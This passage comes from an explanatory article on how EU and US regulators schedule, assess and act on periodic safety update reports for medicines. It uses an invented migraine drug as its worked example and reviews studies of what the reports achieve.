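The criteria have no weights, so two assessors could choose different intervals for the same substance. For the invented drug, PRAC would probably begin with six-month reports, as it does for most new substances, but the later intervals in the table above are guesses. The assessors review the interval every time they assess a report.

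### What lengthens or shortens the interval

Low use of a medicine can be a reason for a longer interval. If only 200 people take a drug for a rare disease, a half-yearly report may contain almost nothing new, and EMA tells assessors that they can wait longer to gather meaningful data. A vaccine for a mass campaign needs more frequent reporting. During a pandemic, the company may have to send a short safety summary every month or two in addition to its regular reports.

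For older medicines, assessors are not supposed to keep a short interval just because a safety question is open. They should consider how serious the concern is, how many patients take the medicine, and whether another six or twelve months could produce enough information to justify action. An unfinished safety study does not justify a short interval either, because the company can submit its results separately. If assessors keep the interval short to learn about a particular harm, they should generally lengthen it once they understand the harm better.

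The interval can also become shorter again. EMA's edition of the guideline lists approval of a new use or patient population as a reason, even for an old product that had moved to infrequent reports. A safety concern, a new form of the medicine or the outcome of a formal EU review can also shorten it.

Suppose that in early 2031 regulators approve the invented drug for children, who were not in the original trials. Under the classic schedule, the company's next lock point would be 1 January 2033. PRAC could instead recommend yearly reports, which would move the lock point up to 1 January 2032. EMA would have to publish the new entry by 1 July 2031 for the change to take effect in time.

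Regulators who can't wait six months for a report can request one at any time. National authorities can do this for medicines they authorised, and EMA can for medicines with an EU-wide authorisation. A company that has not written a report for several years will probably have to prepare a completely new one within the usual 90 days. Regulators may also ask for an extra report when they lengthen an interval, to cover the months before the change takes effect. They have separate procedures for other urgent questions, and EMA advises assessors to bring the next scheduled report forward only rarely.

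### Why most generics are exempt

The EU exempts companies from writing routine reports on generic copies, medicines approved based on long-established use, and registered homeopathic and traditional herbal products. The Dutch Medicines Evaluation Board describes this as a risk-based approach. Without the exemption, 30 companies selling the same tablet might send 30 reports based largely on the same published studies.

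The exemption assumes that somebody else is still reporting on the substance, usually the company that first developed it. That company has to consider all the relevant information, including EudraVigilance cases in which the patient took a generic. Regulators can therefore require the remaining companies to report when the original product leaves the EU market and only generics or similar products remain in more than one country. They do this through a yes-or-no column in the EURD list. They can also require reports when products approved for long-established use have significantly different uses from the original.

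Under EMA's 2026 guidance, neither an unresolved safety question nor a lack of data in the original company's report is enough by itself to require periodic reports from generic makers. EMA expects the original company to gather the evidence instead. This saves work, but regulators then rely on a company that may have only a small share of sales, and so less commercial reason to study the substance closely. Generic makers still have to report individual serious cases through the urgent channel.

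### The United States

American companies follow a different schedule, with fewer adjustments for risk. Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 314.80, a company reports every quarter for three years after US approval and once a year after that. CIOMS recorded the same schedule in its survey more than 30 years ago. A parallel rule covers biological products. FDA's *Providing Postmarketing Periodic Safety Reports in the ICH E2C(R2) Format* (2016) describes these rules and explains how a company can meet them with the international report.

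The American rules never extend the interval to three years, and they apply to each approved application, including those for generic copies. If FDA also approved the invented drug on 1 January 2026, the company would owe 12 quarterly and 7 yearly reports over ten years, compared with 8 reports under the classic EU schedule.

The standard US report is also a different document, the periodic adverse drug experience report (PADER). A company that wants to send a PBRER instead must ask FDA for a waiver. A company that already has a waiver to use the older PSUR format can switch to the PBRER without asking again, as long as it keeps the same dates and frequency.

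As a condition of the waiver, the company must also submit the individual cases from the period that did not qualify for urgent reporting, a list of all the cases it sent in, and an account of any changes to the US label, with a copy of the label in force at the lock point. It can move its lock point from the anniversary of US approval to an international date as long as it leaves no period unreported, for example by submitting overlapping reports or one extra PADER to cover the gap.

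FDA is much less flexible about frequency. During the first three years, a company can ask to submit a PBRER every 6 or 12 months instead of quarterly reports, and FDA decides case by case. After that, the company must report every year. If it writes a PBRER only every three years, it must submit a report in another accepted format, such as the PADER, for each of the two years in between.

The company with the invented drug would do best if FDA accepted the EU's dates for the first three years. It could then send all eight PBRERs to both regulators and add four PADERs for FDA, with lock points in January 2031, 2032, 2034 and 2035. That makes 12 documents over ten years instead of 27. If FDA refused to relax the quarterly schedule, the company would also have to send PADERs for the missing quarters. The international format can therefore remove much of the duplication, but the two regulators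 still require reports at different intervals.

The schedule also varies by country. Australia's regulator, the TGA, usually asks for yearly reports for three years after it registers a medicine, or after changes to the registration.

### A statistical tool for setting intervals

When EU regulators created their list in 2012, they gave 1,880 of its 3,349 entries an interval of 13 years, with a lock point in 2025. Most were old products with no safety issue that seemed to need frequent review. This let regulators concentrate on newer substances, but it also put more than half the list's lock points in the same year.

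Some of those entries later disappeared as products left the market or regulators merged entries. By February 2022 the list had 3,085 entries, and 1,188 of them still had a lock point in 2025. Regulators expected reports on about 868 entries in a typical year, excluding the 1,188 deferred entries. Those would have more than doubled the total for 2025.

PRAC asked for a statistical method to spread the work according to risk. Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues, most of whom worked for EMA, built the EURD tool to do this. They could not match 67 of the deferred entries to EMA's product database, so they left those for experts to consider individually. They also added 11 entries that shared a substance category with deferred ones, which brought the total for the tool to 1,132.

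They began by asking national regulators which of 17 possible criteria mattered most for setting an interval. Twenty-four representatives from 16 authorities replied, and the researchers selected eight criteria. The same panel then proposed intervals for 45 substances that covered a wide range of illnesses, and the researchers averaged the answers for each substance. Finally, they fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the panel's average interval from data that EMA already held:

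$$
\ln(1+F)=\beta_0+\beta_1\ln(1+Y)+\beta_2\ln(1+S)+\beta_3\ln(1+R)+\beta_4\ln(1+C)+\beta_5\ln(1+P)
$$

Here $F$ is the interval in years and $Y$ is the time since the substance's first EU authorisation. $S$ is the number of safety signals in the last three years that led to regulatory action, and $R$ is the number of formal safety reviews (referrals). $C$ is the number of cases in EudraVigilance over the last three years, and $P$ is the number of those involving exposure during pregnancy. The researchers left out the count of fatal and life-threatening cases because it rose and fell almost exactly with the total number of cases.

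The formula explained up to 70% of the variation in the panel's intervals. Age had the most influence, with older substances getting longer intervals. One signal that needed regulatory action shortened the predicted interval by about 5 months, as did about 21 reported cases. Those figures are rough guides because the formula uses logarithms, so 21 more cases make a large difference for a substance with none but almost no difference for one with 10,000.

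The model is based on only 45 substances, and only age and signals had a statistically significant effect. It omits exposure because EMA had estimates for only some of the substances. Two medicines with 500 reported cases each therefore look equally worrying by case count, even if one has ten times as many users. The researchers fitted the formula to regulators' opinions, so it predicts the interval a panel would choose, which may not be the interval that would catch the most harm.

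To test the tool, the researchers used it to propose intervals for another 118 entries and asked the same group of experts whether they agreed. The sixteen who replied agreed unanimously on 79 entries, and at most two of them disagreed on any of the others. Because the experts saw the tool's answer before giving their own, this was an easier test than asking them for an interval first and then comparing it with the prediction.

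The tool's proposed interval was 9 to 10 years for 77.4% of the deferred entries and at least 5 years for all of them. These intervals would still increase the share of all entries on the list with intervals of seven years or more from 17% to 46%.

### How capacity affects the dates

The tool could suggest the interval between a substance's reports, but regulators still had to set the date of the first one. The researchers therefore simulated different yearly limits on the number of entries regulators would review. They also tested the effect of moving substances with intervals of two, three or four years to five years, which would free some assessors for the deferred entries.

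| Intervals for other substances | Yearly limit on reviews | When regulators finish the deferred entries |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 868 | Some still waiting in 2100 |
| Unchanged | 955 | 2059 |
| Unchanged | 1,000 | 2038 |
| Unchanged | None | 2035 |
| Some extended to 5 years | 830 | 2045 |
| Some extended to 5 years | 1,000 | 2026 |
| Some extended to 5 years | None | 2035 |

With other intervals unchanged, raising the limit from 955 to 1,000 reviews a year brings the finish forward by 21 years. The two rows differ only in how many reviews assessors can do, not in the medicines or their risks. Regulators of AI models would face the same constraint if each report needed a careful reading.

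Extending other intervals would have cleared the deferred entries by 2026, but it would also have made reports less frequent for 733 substances that regulators had previously thought worth reviewing every two to four years. EMA chose instead to keep those intervals and raise the workload by about 15%, from 868 to 1,000 reviews a year. The number would still reach about 1,100 in some years, as substances came back for their next review. The researchers describe the figure of 1,000 as arbitrary.

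So capacity affected the schedule at least twice, first when regulators put off 1,880 entries until 2025, and again when they chose how quickly to work through those that remained. This may be reasonable, since an assessor who spends a week on a cough remedy that has been on sale for 50 years can't spend it on a new cancer drug. Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues think the effect on patients will be minimal, because the rest of the safety system continues to monitor every medicine. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it, and the safety of a 10-year interval depends on the monitoring between reports.

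The decision may also affect patients outside Europe, since some other regulators use the EU's dates. An August 2023 list from the Egyptian Drug Authority (2023) still gave some eye drops a 13-year interval, with a lock point in October 2025 and the following report due in December 2038.

### What happened in 2025

PRAC endorsed the new intervals in November 2022, and EMA began gradually moving the deferred entries to new dates, following the plan for 1,000 reviews a year. The researchers describe this as a one-off exercise, though PRAC could use the tool again.

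The rush that regulators feared does not seem to have arrived in late 2025. According to monthly statistics from EMA (2025), PRAC appears to have handled 91 single assessments in September, 77 in October and 69 in December. At that pace, regulators would complete about 950 in a year, which is close to the plan and far below the 2,000 or so that the original dates implied. These figures can't rule out a later peak, however, because a report with a lock point late in 2025 would not reach the end of its assessment until 2026.

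## What does the regulator do with the report?

EU assessors review all the reports on an active substance together, whichever companies wrote them. This is fairly new for many medicines. A company can hold an EU-wide authorisation from the European Commission or national authorisations from individual countries. Before 2015, companies with national authorisations sent their reports on the same substance to different authorities at different times, according to *Optimising safety information for medicines in Europe throughout product lifecycle* (2017), an EMA statement reprinted by Wired-Gov. EU regulators had already agreed to review these reports jointly, but when they issued their main guidance on periodic reports, EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VII* (2013), they put off joint reviews of substances with only national authorisations until they had the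 money.

### Following one report

The invented migraine tablet, with its six reports of liver failure, can show how the single assessment works. In this example, the original company has an EU-wide authorisation for the tablet, and a second company sells the same substance as a nasal spray under national authorisations in two countries. Other companies sell generic copies of the tablet and do not have to write periodic reports.

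Both companies upload their reports to the PSUR repository, a central EU database whose use has been compulsory since June 2016. EMA checks that the files are in the right technical format, but nobody checks their content at this stage. If the spray company fails to submit a report, EMA contacts it and starts assessing the tablet report anyway.

PRAC appoints a lead assessor, called the rapporteur, because at least one of the products has an EU-wide authorisation. If all the authorisations were national, the choice would fall to the CMDh, a group through which the national authorities coordinate their decisions, and it would appoint one country to lead. The timetable is the same either way. EMA gives these day counts:

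| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The assessment starts on a date that EMA has published |
| 60 | The lead assessor issues a preliminary assessment report |
| 90 | Companies, PRAC members and national authorities send comments |
| 105 | The lead assessor updates the report, if necessary |
| 120 | PRAC adopts its recommendation |
| 134 | If PRAC recommends action, a second body gives its opinion |
| Up to 201 | The European Commission makes a decision, where the procedure requires one |

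At day 60, EMA sends the preliminary report to both companies, so each can read the assessor's comments on the other's data. The rapporteur might ask the tablet company whether any of the six patients had abnormal liver tests before treatment. The company has 30 days to answer and cannot get an extension. Within the same 30 days, it has to comment on any new wording the rapporteur proposed for the product information, the official text for doctors and patients. If it opposes a change to its authorisation, it has to explain why.

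The rapporteur then has only 15 days to read the answers and update the assessment. EMA's *Questions & Answers on Periodic Safety Update Report (PSUR) Single-Assessment (PSUSA)* (2026), revised in April 2026, tells assessors to ask only questions that could lead to regulatory action or are critical to judging the benefit-risk balance, and to leave out those that are "merely nice to have". If an important question needs more time, assessors usually raise it for the next report. When that report is more than a year away, they can ask for the data sooner, for example two to six months after PRAC's recommendation for a medicine with an EU-wide authorisation.

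The tablet company wants to restrict its own product to patients whom other treatments have not helped. Because this would narrow an approved use, PRAC should discuss the case at its meeting the month before it adopts a recommendation. A company that strongly disagrees with the updated assessment has two working days to object in writing and to say whether it wants to argue its case before PRAC in person. It can request this hearing only if the assessor proposes one of the more serious measures, such as a suspension, a lower dose, a restriction of use or a new contraindication (a group of patients who must not take the medicine).

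The process is slow. The company may take 70 days after the data lock point to submit a yearly report, and the Commission's decision may come 201 days after the assessment starts. The decision may therefore come 271 days after the data lock point, plus any wait between the submission deadline and the start of the assessment. If the company learned of a reaction just after the previous lock point, the decision could come 21 months later.

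### The possible outcomes and what makes them binding

PRAC's recommendation has to be one of four:

- **Maintain** the authorisation as it is.
- **Vary** its terms, for example by adding a warning to the product information or removing an approved use.
- **Suspend** it until the company meets stated conditions.
- **Revoke** it.

PRAC can also call for a safety study, an updated risk management plan or close monitoring of a particular harm. The recommendation includes the views of any members who disagree, with their reasons.

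If PRAC recommends maintaining the authorisation, the procedure ends at day 120. Assessors ask whether new data have changed the benefit-risk balance, so EMA warns that "unchanged" does not mean PRAC has endorsed every existing use.

PRAC only makes recommendations, so any action needs a second step to become binding. For the tablet and the spray, the recommendation goes to the CHMP, EMA's main scientific committee for human medicines, because the tablet has an EU-wide authorisation. The CHMP can disagree with PRAC but must explain its scientific grounds in detail. The European Commission then issues decisions that change the tablet's authorisation directly and require the two countries where the spray is sold to act within 30 days.

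When all the authorisations are national, the recommendation goes to the CMDh instead. If its members agree unanimously, their position binds the national authorities without a Commission decision. If only a majority agrees, the Commission has to adopt a decision addressed to the member states, so a country that voted against suspending a medicine must still suspend it.

### The effect on other products

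The outcome affects more than the two companies that wrote reports, because PRAC normally adopts one wording for every product in the assessment. It can allow different wording where the products differ, so the nasal spray might get a milder warning if much less of the drug reaches the liver.

The Commission's decision puts the original tablet's new text into effect. The spray company has to apply to its national authorities for the change within 10 days of the decision's publication. Makers of generic copies were not part of the procedure, but they also have to change their texts. They have 60 days from publication if their authorisations are national, or two months from EMA's notice if the authorisations are EU-wide. For a substance with only national authorisations and a unanimous CMDh position, all companies have 105 days from the position, including 45 for translating the text.

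Some conclusions also matter for medicines with other substances. If the assessors found that the tablet was dangerous to take with a common antibiotic, EMA would inform the antibiotic's maker. If the antibiotic has national authorisations, EMA would instead inform the CMDh, which would publish the finding in its minutes. In exceptional cases, PRAC may also conclude that a warning should apply to a pill that combines the same substance with another one. Other companies are supposed to consider whether a recommendation is relevant to their products, even if PRAC has not mentioned them.

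### How much evidence is enough?

EMA's guidance to assessors does not set a minimum number of cases for action. Its general principle is that the more patients have taken a medicine, the more evidence assessors need before they change its product information. This is because wide use normally reduces uncertainty, and coincidental cases accumulate as more people take the medicine.

In the migraine example, for instance, the background rate is 1 case of liver failure per million patient-years. After 100,000 patient-years, the company would expect 0.1 cases by chance, so three reports would be 30 times the expected number. After 30 million patient-years, it would expect 30 cases, and three more would be hard to tell from chance.

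The weakness of this principle is that a widely used medicine also harms more people while regulators wait for better evidence. EMA partly allows for this by telling assessors to consider how severe the cases are, how many patients are exposed, whether there is a plausible mechanism, and what role the medicine has in treatment. At any stage of a medicine's life, a single well-documented case with a definite causal link may be enough, depending on the kind of harm.

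None of the six liver cases meets that standard, so the rapporteur would have to rely on the pattern across them. Adding a warning would probably be easier to justify on this evidence than restricting the tablet's use.

The April 2026 revision made the guidance somewhat more demanding. Under the previous version, EMA's *Q & A on PSUSA* (2017), a clear difference in how often a harm occurred in clinical studies could also be enough without further evidence. EMA has dropped that sentence, though a clear difference in a good trial would presumably still be strong evidence. EMA now asks for particular care when trials show no difference between the medicine and the comparison treatment. If the cause remained uncertain, EMA previously suggested considering whether to classify the harm as an important risk and monitor it further. It now suggests evaluating the harm again in the next assessment.

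EMA also added advice on harms that take years to appear, such as cancer or dementia. Reports about individual patients rarely show whether a medicine caused these illnesses, which are common anyway and have many causes. Assessors can ask the company to focus on comparative studies and published research instead of reviewing hundreds of individual cases.

### What the regulator checks independently

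The company supplies the exposure estimate, the case counts, the literature search and the first judgement of every signal. The assessors judge whether the company's conclusions follow from this material. They work mainly from the report, and EMA does not expect them to routinely search the scientific literature or the EU's EudraVigilance database.

EMA does not expect assessors to compare the company's case counts with those in EudraVigilance. A company might report six cases of liver failure when EudraVigilance contains eight. That would not surprise an assessor, since the two databases hold different cases and the searches may have different cut-off dates. The company is supposed to deal with such differences itself. Under the July 2025 regulation on drug monitoring, companies must monitor EudraVigilance and use its data alongside their other sources. EMA expects them to consider those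 data whenever they evaluate a signal in the report.

Assessors can look beyond the company's report. Under Module VII, EMA may retrieve lists of EudraVigilance cases to support an assessment. A rapporteur who knows of an important study that the company left out can require the company to discuss it. The 2017 guidance also listed a search of EudraVigilance or the literature among the steps that the lead country itself might take after identifying a possible concern, but the 2026 version mentions only further work by the company.

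This division of labour saves assessors time, but an assessor can miss a problem if the company leaves out the relevant data and the assessor has no other reason to suspect it. Two other checks reduce this risk. Regulators look for signals in EudraVigilance independently of the periodic report. If the company's data leave an important question open, PRAC can also consider a study through DARWIN EU, a service that EMA uses to answer safety questions from patients' health records. EMA first checks whether the study is feasible, and PRAC then decides whether to go ahead.

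For the tablet, this could be much like the health-records study the company proposed, except that the regulator would have its own estimate of the harm.

### Poor reports and inspections

An assessor with significant concerns about the quality of a report's data can record them in the assessment as a "quality and compliance" issue, which the company has to fix in its next report. In some circumstances, the concerns can also lead to an inspection of the company's drug-safety system, or inspectors can take them up during an already planned visit. Assessors have a standard form for passing such concerns to the authority that supervises the company.

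EMA does not define how bad a report must be to prompt an inspection. Small differences between the case counts in two parts of a report are not enough, because companies routinely correct duplicate cases and add new information. If the counts differ so much that they could change a conclusion, the assessor can ask for an explanation. A company that does not answer regulators' questions adequately breaches the reporting requirements. Inspectors, rather than assessors, verify the company's case database when they visit.

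EMA tries to prevent many of these problems through its explanatory note for companies, which it also revised in April 2026. Besides the advice on signals and benefits described earlier, the note covers what to supply and what to leave out:

| Subject | Supply | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Individual patients | Clinical evaluations of cases that matter to the argument, with the search terms used to find them | Routine lists of cases; patients' initials, birth dates and identification numbers, unless strictly necessary |
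| Known risks | New information that changes what the company knows about a risk | Detailed discussion of data that only confirm it; a list of every known side effect |
| Studies | Safety findings, with the relevant parts of the study report attached | Any expectation that assessors will review the full study report, which needs a separate submission |
| Product information | Proposed wording based on the report's data, and a statement on whether EU texts need to change | Changes unrelated to those data |

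The company should also explain any inconsistency between the exposure figures in successive reports. If the tablet company's total since launch was 1.5 million patient-years in last year's report and 1.4 million in this year's, either one of the estimates was wrong or the method changed, because the total cannot fall.

Much of the advice aims to reduce the number of questions at day 60. When a company explains its reasoning in the report, it saves time for itself and the regulator, but if it leaves out too much, the assessor may not get the information they need. A reader of a short report has to trust the company's judgment that the omitted data only confirmed what it already knew.

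### Who pays and what the public sees

Companies pay for the assessment. Under a 2014 European Union regulation, EMA charged a fee to the companies with products in the procedure, or to one company if only one had to report. The regulation also set the payment to the national authority that did the work. Joint assessments of substances with only national authorisations began in January 2015, so the new fees probably solved the funding problem that had delayed them. *Regulation (EU) 2024/568* (2024) replaced the earlier rules and, according to EMA's *Fees for human medicines*, entered into force on 1 January 2025.

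EU law requires EMA to publish the final conclusions of the assessment, PRAC's recommendation, any opinion or position from the CHMP or CMDh, and the Commission's decision. If the CHMP or CMDh disagreed with PRAC, EMA must also publish the reasons. For medicines with EU-wide authorisations, the outcome is on the medicine's page on EMA's website. Outcomes for substances with only national authorisations are in a separate data section of the site.

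The list of documents that EMA must publish includes neither the company's report nor the preliminary assessment. The public can therefore read what regulators concluded but cannot routinely compare it with what the company wrote. Before publishing, EMA and the national authorities must remove personal and confidential information unless disclosing it is necessary to protect public health.

Competing companies see more than the public does. EMA does not treat the data that companies present in line with Module VII as commercially confidential, and it does not redact the assessment report before sharing it with all the companies in the procedure. The tablet company can read what the assessors wrote about the spray, though it may use this information only for the procedure. Companies would find it hard to respond to a joint assessment if they could see only part of the evidence.

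### How the United States differs

The US has one national regulator, so it doesn't need to coordinate the views of different countries. FDA also has no provision for assessing all companies' reports on an ingredient together, although one company may cover several of its own products with the same ingredient in a single PBRER. If the tablet and the spray were on sale in the US, their makers would report separately and neither would receive an assessment of the other's data.

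FDA's 2016 guidance covers what companies should send and when, but not how reviewers assess a report. It sets no deadline for the review and doesn't provide for a preliminary assessment, a round of comments or a published conclusion. FDA's reviewers may examine a report as closely as a European rapporteur would, but outsiders can't tell from the guidance.

The documents that accompany the report also differ. In Europe, the company proposes new label wording and PRAC decides on it during the assessment, whereas in the United States the company reports the label changes it has already made.

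American companies also send FDA the individual cases from the period, so FDA reviewers can look at the cases behind a company's figures without asking for them. European assessors could do much the same through EudraVigilance, though EMA does not expect them to do so routinely.

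## Does the report find problems, or is it paperwork?

The most direct evidence comes from the files of the Dutch medicines regulator, which hold both the companies' reports and the assessors' responses. Ebbers and colleagues, a group based mainly at Utrecht University, read these files in confidence and published only combined results. They wanted to know whether a report led to a request from the regulator or a change to the medicine's label (the official product information for doctors).

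### Seventy reports on biological medicines

The study covers medicines made with biotechnology, such as antibodies, hormones and growth factors, that had an EU-wide authorisation. The researchers found 115 and excluded 33 with no report between July 2008 and June 2010, and 12 that shared a report with other products. They took the first report in the period for each of the remaining 70, all in the old format.

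One researcher categorized everything the assessor had demanded or the company had promised. A second person independently scored 14 of the products as a check. The two agreed on nearly all items, but settling their differences changed at least one yes-or-no result for 5 of the 14 products. Each count below could therefore be off by two or three reports.

| Result of the assessment | Reports |
|---|---|
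| Change to the label | 26 of 70 (37%) |
| At least one possible harm to follow up | 58 of 70 (83%) |
| Continued close monitoring of an earlier concern | 55 of 70 (79%) |
| Corrections to quality or presentation | 46 of 70 (66%) |
| Nothing to follow up | 5 of 70 (7%) |
| Change in the overall benefit-risk balance | 0 of 68 |

The last row leaves out two products that regulators had already suspended.

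The paper's abstract and results section disagree on two of these figures. The abstract gives 26 reports with label changes, while the results section gives 27 (39%). The table uses 26 because the subgroup figures add up to 26. The abstract also gives 57 reports with possible harms, while the results section gives 58, and only 58 matches the 83% that both give. These differences don't affect the conclusions.

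Label changes followed 37% of the reports, which is a lot for a document that critics call paperwork. The researchers excluded changes to the wording on harms identified before the assessment, so already known harms do not inflate the figure. However, they did not separate changes that the company proposed from changes that the assessor demanded. A company could have already decided to add a warning and used the report only to announce it, so the 37% is a poor guide to how much the regulator's review added.

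The zero in the last row is unsurprising, because regulators rarely conclude that a medicine's risks outweigh its benefits. *Comprehensive evaluation of post-approval regulatory actions during the drug lifecycle* (2021) followed 40 new drugs that the EU approved in 2009 and 2010, for a median of 10.5 years. Regulators did not suspend or revoke approval for any of them. Companies withdrew five, all for commercial reasons.

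From 2019 to 2022, according to EMA's *Report on pharmacovigilance tasks*, PRAC issued recommendations on more than 3,300 periodic reports. In the same four years it completed 17 formal safety reviews (referrals) and found in four of them that the medicine did more harm than good. Even if all four cases had started with a periodic report, that would be about one in 800 reports. At that rate, the Dutch study's sample of 68 had only about an 8% chance of containing one, so it was too small to tell whether regulators ever find, through these reports, a medicine that should leave the market.

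### What became of the concerns

Before settling a new concern, assessors usually ask the company to review all its data on the suspected harm or to watch for further cases. The researchers could trace the outcomes of these requests for 45 products with at least two reports in the two years.

For 28 of those products, the assessors had raised new concerns in response to the first report, 106 in all. They asked for a full review of the data on 69 and close monitoring of the other 37. In the next report:

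- 7 concerns (7%) led to a label change;
- 55 led to another request for follow-up;
- 31 needed no follow-up;
- the researchers could find no further mention of 11.

These add up to 104, and the paper doesn't account for the other two. Its discussion section also gives the first figure as 9% in one place and 7% in another. The correct figure is 7% (7 out of 106).

The 7% and the 37% count different things. The 37% counts reports, and one label change is enough for a report to be included. A single report can carry many concerns (assessors were closely monitoring up to 34 for one product). The 7% is the share of new suspicions that became a warning by the next report. A low figure isn't bad in itself, because most suspicions should turn out to be nothing. A regulator that wanted 90% of its concerns to end in a warning would have to ignore most weak signals.

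The 7% figure also probably underestimates how many concerns were justified. The researchers stopped at the second report, so they did not count warnings that followed the third. The sample favours products with short reporting intervals, since only those could send two reports within two years, and six months may be too short to gather enough cases of a rare harm.

The 55 is the more worrying number, because about half the concerns moved on to another round of follow-up. Ebbers and colleagues found that assessors rarely closed a concern, because it is very hard to show that a medicine doesn't cause a suspected harm.

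### Does the yield fall with age?

Under the EU schedule, reports are due less often as a medicine gets older. The Dutch data allow a rough test of this approach, because the researchers grouped the reports by time since the product's first approval in any country.

| Age of the product | Reports | Reports leading to a label change |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 5 to 10 years | 26 | 14 (54%) |
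| Over 10 years | 20 | 3 (15%) |

The third row supports long intervals between reports for old products, as the researchers also conclude, although with only 20 reports the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Assessors also raised possible harms in a smaller share of reports on old products than on newer ones. The figures are 60% against 92% in the abstract, but 65% against 90% in the results section.

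The middle row fits the classic schedule less well, because companies move to three-yearly reports after the fourth year, just before the period in which a report was most likely to change the label. The difference between 38% and 54% could easily be chance in groups this small, but these data give no reason to think that new safety findings about a biological medicine stop by its fifth year.

The yield per report is also an imperfect measure for setting an interval, because a report that covers three years includes more time in which something worth reporting could turn up. If these rates applied to the invented drug on the classic schedule, its six reports in the first four years would include about 2.3 with label changes, or one every 21 months. Its two reports in the next six years would include about 1.1, or one every five and a half years. Measured over time, new knowledge does arrive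 more slowly as the drug ages, which is consistent with the schedule's longer intervals.

But the calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that more frequent reports would have found nothing more. If half of the three-yearly reports lead to a label change, the company probably had the evidence for some of those changes a year or two earlier. The delay matters less if someone else was reviewing the same evidence in the meantime.

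The researchers learned little from the length of the interval alone. Label changes followed 31% of reports covering up to six months, 46% of those covering six to twelve months and 35% of those covering more than a year. Old products tend to have long intervals, so the effects of product age and interval length are hard to separate in a sample of 70.

The type of medicine made a clearer difference. Label changes followed 58% of reports on cancer medicines and medicines that act on the immune system, and 25% of reports on other medicines. The EU's current criteria for setting reporting intervals can account for this, but a schedule based only on a medicine's age could not.

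The number of patients taking a drug may matter as much as the drug's age. In the 2021 study of 40 drugs, 11 of the 13 drugs with the fewest patients had at most two major regulatory actions in about ten years. These drugs may have been safe, or too few people may have taken them for anyone to find out. Either way, frequent reports on them would have contained little information.

### Counting from the other end

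Other studies start from the safety problems that regulators acted on and count how many came from a periodic report. Ebbers and colleagues cite two, one by Alvarez and colleagues (2010) and one of their own. The first found that 64% of a selected group of adverse reactions were first detected through periodic reports. The second, on biological medicines, found that assessments of these reports contributed to 38% of regulatory actions after approval.

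These percentages can't be compared with the 37%. Suppose regulators change a medicine's label ten times in ten years, and four of the changes come from periodic reports. If the company wrote eight reports, half of them led to a label change. If it wrote 19, as the American schedule requires, 21% did. In both cases the reports account for 40% of the changes. The share of reports that lead to a label change depends heavily on how many reports regulators require.

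The second kind depends on what the other channels catch. If better screening of case databases had caught three of the four problems first, the reports' share would have been 10% instead of 40%, even though the reports were no worse. The 64% is probably out of date for this reason. Alvarez and colleagues were testing whether statistical screening of EudraVigilance could have detected problems earlier, and regulators now do that screening routinely.

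Periodic reports contributed less often to urgent label changes than to others in a Utrecht analysis of 133 safety-related changes for 15 biological medicines. The analysis counted a change as urgent if the company also had to write to doctors about it. Assessments of periodic reports contributed to 48 of the 109 less urgent changes (44%) but only 2 of the 24 urgent ones (8%). Reports from doctors and patients about individual cases contributed to 14 of the 24 urgent changes. Overall, periodic reports contributed to 50 of the 133 changes, which is again 38%. Each of the 15 medicines had received at least one urgent warning, so they were probably riskier than average.

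The report's designers intended roughly this, since they never meant the report to be an alert. It seems to be a moderately important source of slower, less dramatic changes to what doctors know about a medicine, such as a newly listed side effect or a higher estimate of how often a known one occurs.

Neither kind of percentage can show whether the changes would have happened without the reports. Every company had to report, so the researchers had no medicines without reports for comparison. They call this a major problem in judging the system.

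The EU may have accidentally created such a comparison when it postponed the reports on many old substances until 2025. If assessors now find harms that the urgent channel and database screening missed for 13 years, the number of those harms would be a fairly direct measure of what the reports add, at least for old substances. If they find almost nothing, that would be good evidence for the ten-year intervals.

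### What EMA's own counts add

EMA publishes a yearly count of its recommendations on periodic reports, but not how many of them recommended changing an authorisation. *Key figures in 2025* gives 906 recommendations for the year, slightly below the 950 or so that the autumn's monthly counts implied. Of the 906, 604 concerned single medicines with EU-wide authorisation, 257 concerned substances with only national authorisations, and 45 covered both. Someone could work out how many recommended a change from the individual outcomes on EMA's website, which would give a much larger and more recent sample than the Dutch one.

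EMA reports that new safety data led to changes in the product information of 432 medicines in 2025. It does not break these changes down by source, so it is unclear how many came from periodic reports.

The agency says much more about its other method, continuous signal detection. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), its staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025. They closed 894 without further action and had passed 33 to PRAC by the end of the year. National authorities contributed another 27, so PRAC assessed 60 in total. The outcomes were:

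- 26 led to a change in the product information;
- 12 needed only routine monitoring;
- 21 were still open at the end of the year;
- 1 led to a formal safety review.

In 2025, 43% of the signals PRAC assessed led to label changes, compared with 37% of the Dutch reports, but others had already screened out most of the weak signals before PRAC saw them. Totals are a more useful comparison. Signals led to 26 changes in 2025, and periodic reports would have matched that if only 3% of their 906 assessments had led to a label change. In the Dutch study, the rate was 15% even for the oldest products. If rates today are anywhere near the Dutch ones, periodic reports still produce more label changes than the signal procedure does, though they also take far more work.

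The two methods also overlap. EMA's list of the 60 signals shows that PRAC deferred 8 of the open ones to an upcoming periodic report, including lupus of the skin with the blood pressure medicine amlodipine and hair loss with the asthma medicine mepolizumab. Companies are also to follow the issue in their periodic reports for the 12 signals that needed only routine monitoring and for one of the 26 that led to label changes. So PRAC handed 21 of the 60 signals, about a third, to periodic reports in some form. Regulators need a way to follow up a signal when the evidence is too weak to act on but too strong to drop.

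Regulators can also require a company to study a particular safety question after approval, or agree with it on such a study. *Identifying regulatory outcomes of Non-interventional Post-Authorisation Safety Studies (PASS)* found published regulatory outcomes for 39 such studies, of which 9 (23%) led to a change in the product information and 8 to new or revised precautions. These studies changed the label less often than routine reports did in the Dutch sample. They are not worth less for that, because a good study that finds no harm can end a suspicion, which seems difficult to do with periodic reports.

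### The case against the reports

The oldest complaint is that the reports are too long. The median report in the Dutch study had 396 pages and described 305 individual cases. Without the lists of cases, the median was 69 pages. The longest report had 30,901 pages. An assessor who read one page a minute for eight hours a day would need 64 working days to finish it, which is longer than the 60 calendar days a lead assessor now has to produce a first opinion. Surely nobody read it that way, so it is unclear why the company had to send it. The assessors' own reports had a median length of 17 pages.

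BIO made the same complaint on behalf of companies. Ebbers and colleagues say that companies and regulators both spend significant resources on the reports, but they give no figure.

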